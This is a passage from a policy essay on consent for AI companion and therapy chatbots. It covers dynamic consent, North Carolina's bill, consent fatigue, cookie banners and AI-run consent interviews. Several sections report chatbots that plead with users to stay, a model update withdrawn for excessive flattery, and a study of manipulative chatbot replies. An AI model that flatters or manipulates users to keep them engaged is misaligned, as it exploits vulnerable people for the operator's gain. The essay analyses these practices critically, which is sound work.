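The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, northern Italy, has worked this way since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 people joined, well above the target of 10,000. To take part, people must agree to some things, such as the storage of their samples. They can decide others freely and change their answers online or by phone at any time. These optional choices include who may share their data, whether researchers may contact them again, which health results they want to hear, and what happens to their samples if they die.

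Few people changed their first choices, though participants said they valued being able to. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites research suggesting that the preferences people state at the start don't reliably predict their later opinions. Some people who kept their settings may have been content with them, but others have probably stopped thinking about them.

*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns that people can develop "consent fatigue" when researchers ask them for consent again and again with little benefit to them. They may decline to join or drop out, and those who stay may agree out of habit, so that their consent is no longer valid. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* suggests a compromise: people agree once to a broad purpose, then get an email about each new use with a link to opt out. Its authors knew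 of nobody who had tried this.

### Which changes to a companion need a new yes

A biobank participant who refuses a new study loses nothing, because her blood stays in the freezer. If Maya refuses a new version of Julian, she may lose Julian altogether. The company should therefore save its questions for changes that let it do something new to her, and give notice of the rest:

| Change | Ask Maya first | Notice is enough |
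|---|---|---|
| Memory | Julian starts keeping what she says between chats | Julian will keep less than before, and she has time to save a copy |
| Personality | Julian starts to plead, or to do anything else meant to keep her talking | Julian follows long stories better |
| Sexual content | The company adds it | The company removes it and refunds her if she paid for it |
| Advertising | Julian recommends products that someone has paid to promote | A labelled banner appears beside the chat |
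| Price | The company wants to charge her more | The price falls |

Replacing the whole model belongs in the middle column. The company should describe the differences it knows about and let her try the new version beside the old one before she decides. It shouldn't treat her silence as a yes. If she misses the email because she is in hospital, the company should pause her account and keep Julian's memory for several months so that she doesn't lose everything.

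The low rate of change in CHRIS suggests that Maya would rarely open a settings page, so her default settings matter more than the number of switches on it. Paid recommendations should be off until she turns them on. The company could use the biobank compromise for smaller changes, sending one message every few months with a link to decline anything optional.

### Renewed consent in North Carolina's bill

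The bill from the North Carolina General Assembly would require companies to give clear notice of any material change to their terms of service and to obtain renewed consent. This is better than treating continued use as agreement. But the duty applies only to changes in the terms, and a company can transform a companion without changing them. Luka could have removed erotic roleplay, and OpenAI could have replaced GPT-4o, without triggering the duty if their terms already let them alter features at any time.

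The bill's separate opt-in at each new interaction wouldn't fill the gap. Maya would click through the same four statements the night before the new model arrived and the night after, and each statement would be equally true of both models. The bill might even push the company into a change she would refuse, because the company would have to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and it could do that by making Julian less warm. A small amendment would help by counting a new model, a change in memory or a new source of revenue as a material change, whether or not the terms mention it.

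### What Maya can take back

The simplest way to withdraw is to stop talking. Withdrawing should take one step, which should also end the billing, the notifications and any messages Julian sends unprompted. Some companions make leaving harder by pleading with users to stay, so the company should put the exit in the app's menu, where users can leave without going through Julian.

Deleting Julian's data about her takes more work. The company may hold a transcript, a list of saved facts, a profile it has inferred from both, and backup copies. She needs to be able to erase all of them, and to remove a single fact without losing the rest. North Carolina's bill would give users a right to delete their data only where a chatbot deals substantially with health information. It would also require messages to mental health chatbots to be deleted automatically after 30 days, for both the user and the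 company. That would protect her privacy, but she might want to keep the messages.

People differ on whether deletion should be instant. Someone who erases two years of conversations after a bad night may regret it by morning, and a two-week delay would let her undo it. But someone trying to quit may want the deletion to be immediate and irreversible. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, which covers two forums for people worried about AI, relapse and recovery was the main theme of about 13 percent of the posts classified. The app should offer both instant and delayed deletion, and nobody should use the delay to try to persuade the user to come back.

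She may also want to take Julian elsewhere. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people with companions on general-purpose chatbots. Many of them rebuilt their companions after updates by writing new instructions or moving to another platform. An export can include Julian's description, the saved facts and the transcripts, but usually not the model, and a different model given the same files will write differently. One user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) was grieving because her companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5", though she knew of others who had moved theirs successfully.

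An export can also be useless in practice. In July 2026, at least two Chinese platforms removed the humanlike companions that users had built, on the day new national rules took effect. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) describes a graduate student who saw the notice twelve days before. The platform let people move selected chats to a separate app, but she couldn't move hers because another user had created the character. A restaurant owner, Cheng Yu, didn't try to move her companion. She was telling it to wait for her to get home for dinner when the app displayed a message that the companion no longer existed.

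Maya can't undo everything by leaving. If the company has trained a model on her messages, deleting them doesn't remove what the model learned, and retraining without them would be expensive. The company also keeps what it found out about which pleas work on people like her. And she has told Julian things about her sister that her sister never agreed to share. The company should explain these limits before she starts, because she could otherwise think that a right to withdraw covers everything.

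### Continuity and urgent fixes

The best argument for the provider is that some changes can't wait for anyone's permission. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update after finding that it flattered people too much, and asking each user first would have been absurd. The people who most enjoyed the flattery would have been the most likely to refuse, and quite possibly the most likely to be harmed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who goes further, warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. This concern has some merit, but a company could use it to dismiss every complaint, even though people also fight to keep things that are good for them.

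The strongest argument on the user's side is that the company invited the attachment, earned money from it and could foresee what a sudden change would do. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships end. They recommend advance notice, a gradual wind-down and readable chat exports. Safety also doesn't fully explain the haste. Italy's regulator was worried about children, but Luka switched off a feature for adults around the world. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI cited low usage and better replacements, neither of which required a deadline two weeks away.

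Some users want a way to keep a model for good. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Users could then keep the model without OpenAI having to run it, but nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to be feeding someone's delusions. That risk seems too great for a model with a known tendency to flatter, though it might be acceptable for a model without serious faults.

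The two interests conflict less if the rule depends on why the company is making the change. The company should be free to stop dangerous behaviour at once, but it should change as little else as it can and explain the change to users within days. When it retires a model to save money or effort, it should give at least three months' notice, run the old and new versions side by side, and refund people for what they can no longer use. Companies would be tempted to call every retirement an emergency, so an outside auditor should be able to see the evidence afterwards. Regulators could follow the same rule when they order a change by requiring immediate protection for children and allowing adults a few months to say goodbye.

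## Whether consent can work at scale

Asking Maya before each important change to Julian would take a few minutes a year. North Carolina's bill would have companies ask at the start of every new interaction, which would take much longer. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word disclosure takes 75 seconds to read. Someone who starts five conversations a day would spend about 38 hours a year reading disclosures, roughly a working week. If a billion people each started one conversation a day, they would spend about 21 million hours a day on disclosures, as much time as 2.6 million people work in an eight-hour shift.

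The assumption about reading speed matters little, because a faster reader saves only a few seconds. The length of the text matters more. The four statements in the bill total fewer than fifty words, so a company that added nothing to them would cut the 38 hours to about six. The number of conversations could matter most, but it is uncertain because the bill doesn't define an interaction.

The least realistic assumption is that people would read the text at all. If they clicked through each screen after two seconds, five screens a day would take them only about an hour a year. The company would have 1,825 records of consent from each person every year, but hardly any would mean much, which is a stronger objection to constant asking than the lost time.

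### Terms that people don't read

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 people sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. A quick-join button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74 percent used it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 percent agreed. The terms let NameDrop share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. 98 percent missed these clauses.

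Older people behaved similarly. York University describes a later version of the experiment with 500 people aged fifty and over, and its news site, YFile, reports that 77.6 percent of them agreed to the privacy policy without opening it.

The results are a little less discouraging for a short disclosure. In 51 seconds, an average adult can read more than 200 words, about the length of the sample page for Lantern, the fictional therapy bot. But the 51-second average may combine a few careful readers with many people who scrolled straight to the button. People who declined NameDrop's terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them, either because reading put them off or because they were suspicious to begin with.

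People also misunderstand short texts. *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension* (2020) reports an experiment in which Austrians saw simple privacy policies that they couldn't skip. Seconds later, most couldn't correctly say what the policies contained. Those who misremembered how the network would reuse their data mostly erred in ways that put their privacy at risk.

Short documents also tend to grow. In *Murky Consent*, the legal scholar Solove (2024) cites studies that found the average privacy policy was 2,514 words long in 2008, and that those of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words a decade later. Google's privacy policy took two minutes to read in 1999 and thirty by 2018. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) raises the same concern about the terms for AI models. A legal word limit like North Carolina's would at least stop this growth.

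### Cookie banners and habituation

Europe has already tried asking for consent at a very large scale. Its websites need permission for cookies, the small files that can track visitors, unless the cookies are essential. Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Senseful Consense*, cite a 2023 study of what visitors did when a banner asked them:

- 68 percent ignored or closed it.
- 25.4 percent accepted all cookies.
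- 5.3 percent rejected them all.
- 0.4 percent opened the detailed settings.

In a survey the following year, 33 percent of about 1,000 internet users said they customised their choices. The two groups may have differed, and people probably also remember the few times they customised their choices.

Removing the option to refuse from the first page of a cookie banner raises consent by 20 to 30 percentage points, according to the research that *SoK* (2023) reviews. *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites a survey of popular websites in which about half the notices had no "Reject All" button. Consent gained by hiding a button doesn't show what visitors want. Makers of AI companions would have the same incentive to hide it. The model bill by Winters and colleagues expressly requires a refusal button as visible as the one for agreeing, but North Carolina's ban on deceptive design doesn't.

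Plainer wording solves only part of the problem. Bećirović and colleagues rewrote the banners of 200 websites and lowered the required reading level from college graduate to seventh grade, but they couldn't supply facts that the original banners had left out. North Carolina's four statements have the same limitation, since they don't mention dependence and rewording them wouldn't add it.

Repetition weakens even a good consent screen. Solove quotes the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, on "click fatigue", in which people get so many requests a day that the requests lose their warning effect and people stop reading them. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) calls the same problem "consent desensitization". According to work cited in *Inform the uninformed* (2023), experienced research volunteers also spend less time on consent forms and often miss important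 information because they assume that all forms are alike. *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) notes that habituation can also make manipulative designs harder to spot.

If Maya has clicked through thirty-nine identical screens, she will probably miss the new line on the fortieth saying that Julian will now plead with her to stay. Frequent notices carry a similar risk. The model bill would require one before the conversation and another every hour, so Maya would see five on an ordinary Friday.

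### Solove's argument against relying on consent

Solove concludes that express consent "cannot scale". Thousands of organisations collect data about each person and use it in many ways. A 2008 estimate put the time needed to read the relevant privacy policies at 201 hours a year. Even someone who read them all couldn't work out what an algorithm would infer after combining her data with other people's. Asking her more often makes her think less about each request, so consent becomes less reliable as the law relies on it more.

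Solove thinks a better procedure for obtaining consent can make things worse. American companies often infer consent from a customer's failure to object. Nobody believes in that kind of consent, which may make companies cautious. A recorded click looks more legitimate and can embolden them. He would treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak permission that comes with duties. The company would have to obtain it by a method suited to the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

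Solove limits this argument to privacy, and some of it applies poorly to chatbots. Maya might use six AI products, not thousands. If each shows her a 300-word page once, she spends seven and a half minutes reading. Most of the 38 hours came from repetition, which a legislature doesn't have to require. She can also notice some of a chatbot's effects on her, such as lost sleep, whereas she would seldom see what a data broker had inferred about her.

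His warning about legitimacy applies much better. If Maya sued, a company that had logged her click every Friday would produce the log in its defense. A law that requires opt-in should therefore state that the click doesn't excuse the company from any other duty.

### Asking once

The obvious remedy is to ask people when they start using a product instead of each time they open it, but they may overlook some of what their consent will cover. Solove gives an example from American law, which used to require a customer's consent each time a company disclosed which video she had watched. Netflix wanted to make sharing on social media easier and lobbied Congress, which changed the law to let one consent cover all her viewing for two years. A customer who agrees while thinking of comedies may forget that she also watches films about addiction.

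A single consent to a chatbot can also go out of date as people start telling it things they hadn't planned to. An expiry date would help, as would asking people about significant changes, which dynamic consent provides for. Even yearly renewal would take only a few minutes per product.

### Grading consent by risk

Solove would also match the procedure to the danger. Low-risk uses would need only notice, riskier ones an opt-in, and the riskiest would need warnings and steps that slow people down. For chatbots, the grades could look like this:

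| What the person is doing | What could go wrong | What the company does | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a train time | A wrong answer | Labels the chatbot as AI and asks nothing | A second |
| Calling a bank and reaching a voice agent | The caller didn't choose an AI and may be stuck with it | Announces the AI and offers a person | Five seconds a call |
| Drafting letters | Errors, and private details in the text | Labels the AI and asks separately about training on the letters | Ten seconds, once |
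| Discussing a divorce with a general-purpose chatbot | Flattery, lost privacy, growing reliance | Explains its limits when the talk turns personal, and asks whether to go on | Twenty seconds, when the use changes |
| Starting a romantic companion | Dependence, and pressure to stay or pay | Explains the risks and how it earns money, checks understanding, and makes "no" as easy as "yes" | Three minutes, and one more after a major change |
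| Starting a therapy bot | A missed crisis, or delayed care | Shows a crisis line, then a page like Lantern's with the name of a responsible clinician | Three minutes, and one more after a major change |

If the company made two major changes to Julian in a year, Maya would spend about five minutes on consent, while someone who asked only factual questions would spend almost no time on it.

The extra steps could do some good even if people read them badly. Solove points out that they make risky practices more expensive. If Julian's company wanted him to plead, it would have to show subscribers another page, and some would leave when they saw it.

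Companies would have a reason to grade their own products too low, much as makers of therapy bots describe them as "wellness" products. A regulator should set the grade by what a product does, such as whether it simulates affection, sends unprompted messages or earns more when people stay longer. The grades would still be wrong for some people. A man with psychosis, for example, might come to harm while asking a series of factual questions.

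### Asking when the use changes

A general-purpose chatbot doesn't have one grade, because the same person may use it for a spreadsheet and later for comfort. Oduro proposes both disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges and "downshifts", in which a chatbot becomes less engaging after a set time. To ask for consent at the right moment, a company has to detect that the use has changed.

Detection will produce many false alarms because most users aren't at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of possibly heightened attachment, or 1,500 in every million. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 users with these signs and 9,985 without them, so nearly nine in ten of its prompts would go to the wrong person.

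Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what the prompt does. If it asks a twenty-second question, the false alarms would take about 55 hours in total across a million people, while showing all of them a 300-word page would take more than 20,000 hours. If the prompt locked the account or alerted a relative, the same error rate would be intolerable. Oduro wants companies to report how often their crisis detection gives false alarms or misses someone, and regulators could ask for the same figures for these prompts.

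The detector also has to analyse the emotional content of private conversations. A cruder trigger, such as three hours of continuous use or four late nights in a row, would avoid this. It would also flag some programmers who are working to a deadline, but they could quickly dismiss the question.

Solove observes that consent requests usually arrive when people want to get on with something else. A request that interrupts someone describing a panic attack to a chatbot is an extreme case. Unless she needs a crisis line, the chatbot could wait for a pause before asking, or ask when she next opens it.

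### Consent interviews run by an AI

An AI could also explain the risks in conversation and answer questions. No company could afford enough human staff to do this for millions of users. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) consider this idea for surgery in *Consent-GPT*. Their hypothetical patient has discussed contraception with her doctor and wants her tubes tied. Over the following weeks she asks an app her questions, and the app sends the transcript to the doctor. On the day of the operation, the doctor briefly confirms that she understands and still agrees.

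Allen and colleagues' case for using AI to obtain patients' consent depends largely on how badly hospitals do it now. Surgeons often leave the consent conversation to junior doctors, sometimes on the morning of the operation. In a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90 percent had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among surgical interns in Ireland, 73.3 percent had never been supervised while obtaining consent. Allen and colleagues suggest that doctors may even have an obligation to use AI if it proves better.

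They recognise that an AI can invent facts, that patients may click through its messages, and that it can't take responsibility as a junior doctor can. They would keep the treating doctor responsible and make developers share liability for errors. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* likewise describes the arrangement as partial delegation.

*Inform the uninformed* tested a consent interview with 238 Americans who were about to take an online survey. Half read a well-designed form. The others went through the same text with a chatbot called Rumi, which presented it section by section and took questions. Rumi's group scored 61 percent on comprehension, compared with 46 percent for the form group. They also spent 7.75 minutes on it, compared with 1.24, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the conversation. At that length, five interviews a day would take one person about 236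 hours a year, so the method is practical only for occasional decisions.

The medical trials are also encouraging. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, reviewed 33 studies, including five in which an AI took part in obtaining consent. In one trial, patients who could question GPT-3 about a heart procedure understood its risks better than patients who had the usual talk with a doctor. In another, men who used ChatGPT before a vasectomy appointment needed 7.7 minutes with the doctor instead of 10.6, and the doctors thought these men understood more. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all the trials, partly because patients could tell whether they were using an AI. They still consider human oversight indispensable.

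Unlike a hospital, a companion company has no treating doctor to check the result, and it loses a subscriber with every refusal. People who talked to Rumi trusted the researcher more than people who read the form did, with average ratings of 5.60 and 4.92 out of 7, but they didn't feel significantly more in control. That extra trust is harmless in a survey about social media, but a company could use it to sell. *Inform the uninformed* itself warns against personalising such interviews in ways that nudge people to take part.

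People may not notice when a chatbot is persuading them to consent. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants compared manipulative and neutral chatbot replies in eleven scenarios. They readily objected to blatant tactics such as false claims of authority, but often missed flattery and excessive politeness or took them for ordinary help. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting. The study is small, but a consent interview would be full of this kind of politeness.

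Julian shouldn't conduct the interview, and ideally neither should his company. An independent service could do it, with no access to Maya's past conversations and no payment that depends on her answer. If a company ran its own interviews, an auditor could randomly give some new customers a neutral written page instead. If the interview produced far fewer refusals than the page but no better understanding, it would be working as a sales pitch. Everyone should also be able to choose the written page, so that people who don't want to talk to an AI can refuse without having to talk to one.

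### Duties that apply whatever the user agreed to

Lawmakers could instead put most of the burden on companies. Solove uses food safety to show that the law already limits which risks people can accept. A shopper doesn't consent to tainted food by buying it, though she can still buy food that is merely unhealthy.

The North Carolina General Assembly's bill contains such a limit in its duty of loyalty. A company may not design a chatbot in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests, or influence users towards results that harm those interests. The duty applies even to users who click "I understand". If a version of Julian pleaded with Maya to stay up, and this harmed her while making the company money, the company would very likely be in breach.

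Another clause requires companies to use reasonably effective systems to "detect and prevent emotional dependence" and to put a user's psychological wellbeing ahead of their interest in keeping her engaged. These duties apply only to chatbots designed for social connection, emotional support or extended conversation that mimics human interaction. The last category could include a general-purpose chatbot. The bill doesn't define emotional dependence, so a company would have to guess whether Maya's Fridays count as dependence.

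Winters and colleagues would rely more on liability. Their model bill treats chatbots as products and makes a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. There is a good argument for making companies pay, because they know more about their products than users do and can spread the cost of injuries through prices or insurance. Liability would also give them a reason to find dangerous features before anyone was hurt, and it wouldn't require Maya to read anything.

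The rule is very broad, however. The bill doesn't define injury or expressly require the chatbot to be defective. A company might face a claim for a man's distress after its chatbot accurately told him that his symptoms suggested cancer. In the hardest cases, a user would also have to prove causation, and it is difficult to show whether months of conversation caused a depression or followed from it. Companies might respond by refusing to talk to people who seem fragile, some of whom have nobody else to ask. Holding companies liable only for harm from features they knew or should have known were dangerous would reduce this pressure, but injured users would have more to prove.

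Specific design limits are easier to follow and enforce. Oduro would ban chatbots from discouraging people from leaving, encouraging them to isolate themselves, or suggesting that the chatbot is physically nearby. A company can check its product against such a list before release. But it can also look for tactics the list omits, so a general duty of loyalty is still useful.

### The choice to refuse

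Defenders of consent can accept all this and still object that good design doesn't amount to permission. A surgeon who operates perfectly on an unwilling patient has wronged her. Stay could make its simulation of Simon's father gentle, honest and easy to switch off, and Simon could still reasonably say that he never wanted to hear from it. The opt-in would protect him better than North Carolina's duty of loyalty, which might not even cover him. That duty protects users who give the company personal information or enter an "information relationship" with it, and Simon has never opened the link.

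Duties also require someone to decide what is in Maya's interests. A regulator may think no one benefits from a romance with software, while Maya thinks Julian got her through a bad year. For this reason, Solove opposes abandoning consent. If the law overrode every choice people made with poor information or under some influence, it would leave them very few choices.

The charge of paternalism is stronger against some duties than others. A ban on pleading when Maya says goodnight restricts the company and leaves her free to talk until morning. The duty to prevent dependence could restrict Maya herself if the company complied by making Julian cold or cutting her off when she was content. Mandatory consent is also open to the charge because it makes adults sit through an explanation they may not want. A three-minute explanation before using a companion is a small imposition, but spending 38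 hours a year on explanations is not.

North Carolina could keep most of the protection by changing the word "prevent" in the dependence clause. The company would then have a duty not to cause dependence through features meant to keep people talking. If it saw signs of dependence anyway, it would have to tell Maya and offer her ways to cut down. It could not end the relationship for her own good unless she was in serious danger.
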